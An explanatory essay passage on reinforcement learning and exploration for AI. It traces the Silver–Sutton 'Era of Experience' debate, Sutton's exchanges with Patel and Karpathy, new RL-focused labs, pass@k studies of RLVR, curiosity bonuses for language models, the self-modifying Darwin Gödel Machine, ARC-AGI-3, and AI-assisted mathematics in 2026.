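In April 2025, David Silver and Richard Sutton made a related case in terms of RL. Silver had led the work on AlphaGo, and Sutton had invented several of the main methods of RL and won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. In Silver and Sutton's *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, they predicted that AI systems would soon learn mostly from the results of their own actions. They describe four features of such agents:

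1. They live in one long stream of experience. A health assistant, for example, might follow a user's sleep and diet for months and keep learning, whereas most LLMs treat each conversation as a fresh start.
2. They act on the world and observe it directly, by running code, operating a computer or controlling laboratory equipment, as well as by exchanging text with people.
3. Their rewards come from what happens in the world. An agent looking for stronger materials could use measurements of strength.
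4. They plan and reason about the consequences of their actions, and may find ways of thinking that do not resemble human language.

Their claim that human data imposes a ceiling rests mainly on the third feature. Developers often train LLMs on the judgements of people who read an answer and rate it. If the rater does not see why an unusual idea is good, the model learns to avoid it. Silver and Sutton want the reward to come after the consequences. A person can still provide it, for example by rating a cake after eating it, but an expert's judgement of the recipe alone would not count.

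They make a similar argument about imitation. An AI trained on human thought from 300 years ago would have reasoned about physics in Newton's terms, and no amount of such reasoning would have replaced experiments. They conclude that agents trained on human data "cannot go beyond existing human knowledge".

That conclusion conflates two kinds of training. An LLM that only imitates text or pleases raters may well have such a ceiling. But developers were already using RL with verifiable rewards, which trains an LLM on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code. The model starts from human text, but its reward does not depend on whether a person likes the solution. Silver and Sutton's leading example, DeepMind's mathematics system AlphaProof, worked in much the same way. It started with about 100,000 human proofs and then generated 100 million more by trial and error.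 AlphaProof supports their case for learning from experience, but it does not show that human data holds an agent back. The AI mathematics of 2026 is a better test of whether there is such a ceiling.

Silver and Sutton also briefly attributed the field's loss of interest in exploration to strong priors from human data, which "reduced the reliance on exploration". OpenAI's Minecraft experiment fits this explanation. They thought the field had lost something by relying on human data, because an agent guided by human habits may never try what people have not tried. They expected new exploration methods to find behaviour "radically different from human priors", but did not describe any of these methods.

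Curiosity appears once in the essay's main text, in a list of older RL methods. Intrinsic reward appears only in a footnote, about a reward that the system builds from signals in the world to satisfy its user. So the essay called for a return to RL and, more vaguely, to exploration, but not to novelty bonuses.

A chart in the essay shows the share of the field's effort going to RL rising in an era of simulation, falling in an era of human data and then rising again. Silver and Sutton label it a sketch, and it contains no measurements. It illustrates how two leading RL researchers saw the period, but it isn't evidence of how much effort actually shifted.

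### Sutton and Patel on infants and imitation

On 26 September 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published his interview *Richard Sutton*. Patel argued that LLMs could be the starting point for learning from experience. Sutton disagreed, and much of their argument was about children.

Patel said that children begin by imitating the people around them. Sutton responded by asking about the first six months, when he saw infants waving their hands and moving their eyes without anyone showing them which movements to make. He called imitation a small addition to trial and error and to learning which events follow which. He said that squirrels learn about their world without school, and that understanding a squirrel would take researchers most of the way to understanding human intelligence.

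Patel replied with an example from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. Hunting seals in the Arctic takes many steps, from making the bait to preparing the meat safely, and no one could work them all out alone, so young hunters have to copy their elders. Sutton accepted this but still thought such copying was a small addition to what people share with other animals.

Sutton and Patel disagreed less about the facts than it seemed. A child who hears a word has a sound to aim for, but nobody supplies the muscle movements that produce it. An LLM in pretraining is given the exact output it should have produced, the next word. Sutton is right that children hardly ever learn that way, but Patel is also right that children learn what is worth trying from other people's behaviour, which guides them as a prior guides an agent.

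### Whether an LLM is a good place to start

Patel argued that pretraining lets a model get some answers right, and that RL can then build on those successes. Sutton denied that what a model learns in pretraining counts as prior knowledge. He argued that a prior is a first guess at the truth, so something must be able to show whether it is right or wrong. In RL, the reward does this. In his view, an LLM that has only learned to predict text has no goal in the world, so there is no right thing for it to say.

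Patel pointed out that LLMs trained with RL had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, so they seemed to have the goal of solving problems. Sutton answered that mathematics involves working out the consequences of assumptions, while the physical world "has to be learned". This narrows his objection quite a bit, since it allows that an LLM could have a goal in mathematics. The open question is whether the same approach works where an agent has to find out how things behave.

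Sutton's other reason was historical. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, he had argued that methods built on human knowledge eventually lose to general methods that use more computing power. He told Patel that starting with human knowledge isn't necessarily a mistake in principle, but had always turned out badly in practice. He guessed that this was because researchers become attached to the knowledge they have put in. This history is a reason to be wary of LLMs, but it doesn't show what is wrong with them.

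Patel also asked how an agent could learn to build a company, when the payoff might come once in ten years. Sutton's answer was temporal difference learning, one of his inventions. The agent learns to predict its eventual reward, and a rise in the prediction reinforces the action that caused it. For example, a chess player who captures a piece can learn that the move was good before the game ends.

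This helps with long delays, but not with the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent that never reaches the key has no reward to predict. A curiosity reward is one way to give such an agent something to learn from, and Sutton came close to proposing one. When Patel asked what the reward should be for a general agent, Sutton said it could be anything, such as winning at chess or finding nuts, but that it should also have a part to do with "your increasing understanding of your environment", which he called a sort of intrinsic motivation. Rewarding increased understanding is closer to Schmidhuber's idea of rewarding progress in prediction than to a novelty bonus. Sutton did not say how to measure understanding.

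### Replies from Patel and Karpathy

A week later, Patel said in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025) that he now understood Sutton's view better. He accepted that LLMs do not keep learning during use and that the supply of human data cannot grow the way computing power does. But he thought these were gaps to fill, not reasons to abandon LLMs. He compared human data to fossil fuels, which were a necessary step towards later sources of energy even though they will run out.

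Patel also argued that imitation and RL are continuous with each other. In the interview, he had described predicting the next word as RL over a very short span, because the model makes a guess and finds out whether it was right. The comparison leaves out exploration. In pretraining, the model is shown the right word whatever it guessed, but an RL agent sees only the result of the action it took, so it has to try other actions to learn their results.

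Andrej Karpathy had responded a few days before Patel. In *Animals vs Ghosts*, Karpathy (2025) questioned the two usual examples of learning without human data, AlphaZero and animals. AlphaZero learned Go by playing against itself, but Go is a small closed world. Animals start with a prior from evolution. A newborn zebra can run after its mother within an hour or so, which it could not do if it had to begin with random twitches. Karpathy called pretraining "our crappy evolution", a practical way to get a similar head start from documents.

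He concluded that developers are making "ghosts", imperfect copies of what people have written, rather than animals, though RL might gradually make the ghosts more like animals. He had some doubts about this view and welcomed people trying Sutton's approach. He also worried that LLM researchers were spending too much effort on improving benchmark scores. He ended with a list of ideas they might take from animals, including intrinsic motivation, fun and curiosity.

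Karpathy gave curiosity more weight than Sutton had. He described Sutton's ideal agent as having rewards for "fun" and "curiosity", though Sutton's only comment on the subject in the interview was his remark about understanding. This is consistent with Karpathy's criticism of the games period, because he was suggesting curiosity for agents that already have useful knowledge.

### Oak Lab and Ineffable Intelligence

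In 2026, Silver and Sutton each started a company. Other well-known researchers had also left large laboratories to look for something beyond LLMs. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* mentions Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jerry Tworek, who helped develop its reasoning models. Tworek considers continuous learning one of the last missing pieces. Continuous learning differs from curiosity, because an agent can keep learning for years from whatever happens to it without seeking out anything new.

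Continuous learning is also the aim of Oak Lab, which Sutton founded with his former student Khurram Javed. According to Constantin (2026), in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, Sutton left Keen, the programmer John Carmack's company, to start it. In August 2026, he and Javed explained their plans to partners at the venture capital firm Sequoia in an interview titled *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*.

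Javed said there that developers could do as much pretraining as they liked, but he objected that the model stops learning once people start using it. Sutton called LLMs a breakthrough that covers perhaps a quarter of intelligence, and said that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends".

This sounds milder than what he told Patel, but it is the same view. He had allowed then that human knowledge need not do harm in principle, and he pointed out in August that *The Bitter Lesson* says so too. Nor do he and Javed plan to build on existing LLMs. If a network learns from one new example at a time, it tends to overwrite what it knew. They want to prevent this in two ways:

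- Each connection in the network gets its own learning speed, which the system also learns. Most connections change very slowly, so a new example does little damage to old knowledge.
- The system keeps adding new units with random weights, and training reinforces those that prove useful. Ordinary networks get their randomness only at the start and gradually use it up.

Javed thinks developers would have to use these methods from the beginning of training, because the network has to learn how to learn. The random units are a form of exploration inside the network. They provide new features for the network to try, but do not direct an agent's actions. Sutton and Javed did not propose a curiosity reward.

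Silver has gone further in rejecting human data. He left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, as Kahn reported in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves* (2026). The company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026, and by September it was valued at $5 billion, according to Kahn's *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (2026). In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, two of its investors, Huang and Lin, describe a planned "superlearner" that uses no pretraining or human data. It is supposed to discover everything from basic movement to new science through its own actions.

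Their main evidence is AlphaGo Zero, a version of AlphaGo that learned without human games. They report that its Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, rose from about 3,700 to more than 5,000. A player that far behind would expect to win fewer than one game in a thousand. So human games were unnecessary in Go, and probably a hindrance. Silver had this result by 2017, so his doubts about human data are not new, but he has taken them further since his essay with Sutton. In that essay, Silver and Sutton looked forward to combining self-discovery with the breadth that LLMs get from human data, whereas Ineffable is trying to do without that data.

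The two men now differ on simulation as well. Huang and Lin write that Ineffable's agent will learn "in a world built to teach it". Sutton told Sequoia that any simulation is tiny compared with the real world, and Javed said that agents should learn from simulators they make themselves. When people build a world, they decide what goes into it, so human knowledge can enter through the environment even when the training data contains none.

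Silver's plan also depends more on exploration than Sutton's does, since a system without human data can't start from people's successes. In *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path*, an interview with Wired in April 2026, he described the company's approach as RL, with models that learn new abilities by trial and error. Trial and error requires exploration, which could involve random actions, a curiosity reward or a carefully ordered series of tasks. Huang and Lin don't mention curiosity or any method of exploration.

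Go does not show which of these would be enough. Every game has a winner, and an agent playing a copy of itself wins about half the time, so it gets useful rewards from the start. An agent that has to discover physics would have no equally matched opponent, and it might work for a very long time before it got any sign that it was on the right track.

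## What experiments show about exploration by language models

An LLM usually gets its first reward sooner, because pretraining already lets it solve some problems. RL with verifiable rewards builds on those successes. Suppose a developer asks a model for the remainder when 3¹⁰⁰ is divided by 7, and the model writes eight solutions, two of which end with the correct answer, 4. A program compares each final answer with the stored one and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, without checking the reasoning.

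GRPO, a common algorithm for this kind of training, then compares each solution with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Here the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct solution gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training makes the correct solutions more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

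If all eight solutions are wrong, every reward is 0, so the average and every advantage are also 0. The model learns nothing from the problem, even if one solution went wrong only in its last line. An agent that never reaches the key in Montezuma's Revenge likewise gets no reward to learn from. But an LLM's attempts are far better than random joystick moves, and developers can also ask for more of them. If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem, the chance that every attempt fails is about 85% with 16 attempts and less than 1% with 512.

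### Whether training adds abilities

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes it more reliable at what it could already do. They measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples is right. If each sample has a chance p of being right, this equals 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

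An invented example with two problems shows why the choice of k matters:

| | Chance on problem A | Chance on problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 10% | 2% | 6% | 99.7% |
| After RL | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model looks far better with one try, but with 256 tries the starting model solves both problems almost every time, while the trained model can solve only one.

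Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models. On mathematics, code and problems with images, they compared starting models of 7 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) with versions trained with RL. The RL versions solved more problems at k = 1, but the starting models overtook them as k reached the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter starting model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. In a separate training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

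With so many tries, a model might get some answers right by luck, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models had solved in a set of school mathematics questions. The starting model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the RL version for 23 of 25, so lucky guesses do not explain the result.

Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, traced the losses to problems that a model rarely solves. Small groups of samples seldom include a correct solution to such a problem, so training does little to preserve the model's ability to solve it while training on other problems changes the model. Yue and colleagues thought that better exploration or more interaction with an environment might help.

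### Longer training and newer tests

Researchers at NVIDIA seemed to reach a different answer with a training method called ProRL (2025). They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for thousands of steps on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and following instructions, and reported that it learned to solve some problems that the starting model failed on even with many tries.

In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), who included some of ProRL's developers, tested the released models, allowing thousands of tries per question on most benchmarks. ProRL's second version solved 48 questions that the starting model never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting model could solve. On a hard graph-colouring puzzle, ProRL's first version got 96% right on the first try, compared with 12% before training, but both models reached 100% with 2,048 tries. On a few other puzzles,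 the trained model was still ahead at the largest number of tries. ProRL therefore expanded what the model could solve in some areas, but reduced it overall.

Longer training stopped helping after about 3,000 steps. *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) then raised the number of samples per problem from 16 to 512, and the model began to improve again. This is a simple form of exploration, in which the model makes more attempts at each problem and gets no reward for novelty.

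Studies from 2026 still disagree. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) compared 20 released RL models with the models they started from. The share of problems that only the RL model could solve exceeded the share that only the starting model could solve by at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four sets of mathematics and physics problems. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that appeared to be new successes for RL, and only five held up after more samples or a closer reading. All 20 RL models started from models that already produced long chains of reasoning, which may have left less for RL to add.

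Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) found a clear gain from RL in a more artificial experiment, described in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*. They trained a small model on a puzzle about rewriting strings of letters, so they knew everything it had seen. In pretraining, the model learned single steps, such as turning "ae" into "c" or "bc" into "a". The hard problems needed more steps than its output limit allowed, so it had to find shortcuts, such as turning "bae" straight into "a". Before RL, the model solved none of 32 problems on the two hardest levels, even with 1,024 tries at each problem. After RL, it could reliably solve problems on these levels within 16 tries.

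Abdulsalam and colleagues could also check whether each shortcut was valid. A second model, trained only to imitate its own successful attempts, also tried plenty of shortcuts, but most were invalid. More exploration alone would not have closed the gap between it and the RL model, which did better because its training compared successes with failures and eliminated moves common in failures.

Two tests closer to practical work also favour RL, though to different degrees:

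- Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained a model to search for information. On 100 questions where the second search depends on the result of the first, it gained five questions and lost one. That is a small difference, and chance alone could produce a split at least that uneven about a fifth of the time.
- *AuXSpec* (2026) describes a 27-billion-parameter model that writes formal specifications, which state exactly what a program should do. With 256 tries, it solved 96.3% of problems after RL, compared with 85.7% before. It alone solved 33 problems, while the starting model alone solved one. The gap was still narrowing as the number of tries grew, but this is strong evidence that the pattern Yue and colleagues found is not a general law.

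RL seems to add most where pretraining left more to learn, as in unusual puzzles and formal specifications, and least in school and competition mathematics. But the debate draws too sharp a line between reliability and ability, since a model can in practice gain an ability by becoming more reliable at things it could already do. If a proof takes ten steps and a model gets each one right 10% of the time, it will complete the proof about once in ten billion tries. If training raises each step to 90%, it will succeed about 35% of the time.

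### A curiosity bonus for language models

Some researchers have added curiosity rewards to this training. In *CDE*, Dai, Song and colleagues (2025) first tried counting, as Bellemare and colleagues had done with Atari screens. They turned each solution into a list of numbers, sorted the lists into cells and counted how many fell in each cell. Most solutions landed in the same few cells, because the lists did not capture how their reasoning differed.

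They then used the model's own surprise. As an LLM writes, it gives each piece of text a probability. The bonus B is the average of −log(probability) over the whole solution. If every piece had a probability of 90%, B would be about 0.11, and at 50% it would be about 0.69. Gibberish is also surprising, so they limited the bonus:

total reward = r + ω × min(|r|/κ, αB)

Here r is the reward for the answer, α scales the bonus, κ limits it to a fraction of r, and ω is a weight that falls during training. An unusual correct solution earns more than a routine one, and wrong solutions earn least when the model was most confident in them. If wrong answers score −1, the bonus can train the model away from its most confident mistakes even when every sample fails.

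A second version is for algorithms that use a critic, a network that predicts how much reward a partial solution will lead to. Dai and colleagues trained up to 16 critics on different parts of the data and used their disagreement as the bonus. Critics tend to disagree about unfamiliar material, so this bonus is closer to a visit count.

In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, on about 17,000 mathematics problems. Its average score on four mathematics tests was 48.2 with ordinary GRPO and 50.6 with a surprise bonus. On the 2024 questions from AIME, a difficult American competition, the share of questions it solved at least once in 16 attempts (pass@16) rose from 41.9% to 48.5%. For an algorithm that uses critics, the average rose from 46.5 to 48.6 with 16 critics but hardly at all with two.

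The gain of 2.4 points came from keeping the bonus weight ω high at first and then cutting it sharply. Lowering the weight steadily produced a gain of 0.5 points, and keeping it constant produced none. Dai and colleagues compared these schedules on the same tests as for the main result, so another team should probably expect a gain smaller than 2.4 points. A 2026 survey, *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, lists CDE among several curiosity methods for LLMs and warns that such rewards need careful tuning and can distort what the model learns.

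In *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, Punjwani and Goldblum (2026) added a novelty bonus to DAPO, a variant of GRPO. They measured novelty by applying RND to the model's internal activity as it wrote. The model's solutions became more varied, but it did slightly worse at mathematics and lost some general knowledge. Punjwani and Goldblum explain that the reward tests only mathematics, so nothing in training will repair any damage the search for novelty does to the model's knowledge of other subjects, such as history.

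Their solution was to use two copies of the model:

1. An explorer trains with a reward for correct answers and a bonus for novel ones.
2. A program keeps the explorer's shortest correct solution to each problem, up to 500 solutions in all, and discards any that loop or run too long.
3. A student learns to imitate these solutions, then trains with ordinary RL and no bonus.

The student beat ordinary DAPO, even when DAPO trained for four times as many steps. Go-Explore had used a similar separation, first searching for good routes and then training a network to imitate them. Both results suggest that novelty is more useful as a way to collect experience than as a permanent part of an agent's goals.

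The explorer gets its bonus only for correct answers, because otherwise it could earn reward by producing novel nonsense. The bonus therefore cannot help with a problem on which every sample fails. It helps a model find new ways to solve problems it already solves sometimes, whereas curiosity in Montezuma's Revenge had to help an agent succeed for the first time. The published tests of CDE and this method covered here used models with at most 4 billion parameters, so their value for the largest LLMs is unknown.

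### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Exploration can also take place outside an LLM, with the LLM proposing the changes. In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), Zhang, Hu and colleagues, including Jeff Clune of the Go-Explore group, built a system that rewrites its own program. It is named partly after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical AI that changes its own code only after proving that the change will help. Zhang and colleagues' system tests changes instead of requiring a proof.

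The system starts with one coding agent, a program that lets an LLM read and edit files. It keeps an archive of agents and repeats four steps:

1. It picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents that score well and have few offspring.
2. The parent studies records of its own performance and proposes an improvement.
3. It edits a copy of its own code to make that improvement.
4. The new agent attempts a set of programming tasks and joins the archive if it can still edit code.

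The LLM itself never changes. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a test of repairs to real software, compared with 20% for the original agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The best agent also did better than the original when the researchers gave it a different LLM, so the improvements were not specific to one model.

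In the comparison without an archive, the system always modified its latest working version. It did worse on both benchmarks because a bad change made later improvements harder and the system could not return to an earlier agent. Go-Explore's archive addressed the same problem, called detachment.

The comparison shows that being able to return to an earlier agent helps. It does not by itself show that keeping weaker or stranger agents helps, since a system that always returned to its best agent could also undo a bad change. The winning agent's history gives some evidence that keeping them helps, because two of its ancestors scored worse than their own parents, and a system that kept only the best agent would have dropped them.

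The experiment is a limited test of open-endedness because the agents pursue higher scores on a fixed set of tasks and the system cannot alter its own rules for choosing parents. The system also has no curiosity reward, though its preference for parents with few offspring works rather like a visit count. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a later system called Hyperagents can also edit the procedure for making changes.

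### Unfamiliar games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced a more direct test of exploration. It puts an agent in a game on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares without telling it the rules, the controls or the goal. The agent has to find these out by acting, and later levels combine the same rules in harder ways. The test has 25 public games with 183 levels, and another 110 games that the organisers do not release for general research (*Schema*, 2026).

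The score depends on how many actions an agent needs. The human baseline for each level comes from people playing the game for the first time. An agent that matches it scores 100%, and the maximum for a level is 115%. If a person needs 10 actions and an agent needs 100, the agent scores (10/100)², or 1%. This heavily penalises aimless exploration. The curious agent that Dubey and colleagues trained needed more than a thousand times as many actions as people, so it would score less than 0.0001% on this scale.

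In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol averaged 13.3% on the public games in the organisers' own test. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) reports that the same model reached 85.1% inside software that gave it a memory and had it write a working program of each game's rules, which it could use to predict what its actions would do. With GPT-5.5, an earlier model, the full system scored about 50%, and the version that kept its notes in plain text files scored 38.4%.

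These agents had no novelty bonus, but they came fairly close to the efficiency of first-time human players. They used an LLM's prior knowledge to guess what a game might be about, and tested the guesses by acting in the game. The 85.1% is for the public games, though, which developers can study while they build their software. The unreleased games are a better test of whether the method works on something new.

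### The mathematics of 2026

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with the company's LLM, Claude, and released it on 20 November 2026. Understanding AI reported it in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the day after its release in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The proof bears on Silver and Sutton's earlier claim that agents trained on human data could not go beyond what people already know.

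In Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge describes steering the approach until Claude pulled ahead near the end. Other results depended less on human ideas. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a faster method for finding the cheapest way to connect a network, a problem that had been open for decades. According to Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), they wrote that the method's main ideas were "entirely generated by AI".

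An AI model also found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao noted that the example is very quick to check but highly unlikely to be found by brute force. The model must have had some way to narrow the search, whether from human mathematics, its own practice or both.

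Taken literally, the claim about a ceiling is wrong, because systems first trained on human text have found things that no person knew. These results do not show how much pretraining, RL or long searches each contributed, so they are not evidence for curiosity rewards. They are also compatible with what Yue and colleagues found, because a model that gets individual steps right more often can complete much longer arguments.

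Sutton's reply to Patel about the Mathematical Olympiad also applies here. Mathematics is a special case because its rules are already known. Software can also check any complete proof quickly and reliably, while few experiments give results that are both fast and reliable.

ARC-AGI-3 weakens this reply a little, because its agents had to discover rules that nobody had told them. But people designed those games to be learnable, and each action takes almost no time. In a laboratory, a single test may take weeks and give an ambiguous result, so an agent would have to choose its experiments much more carefully.
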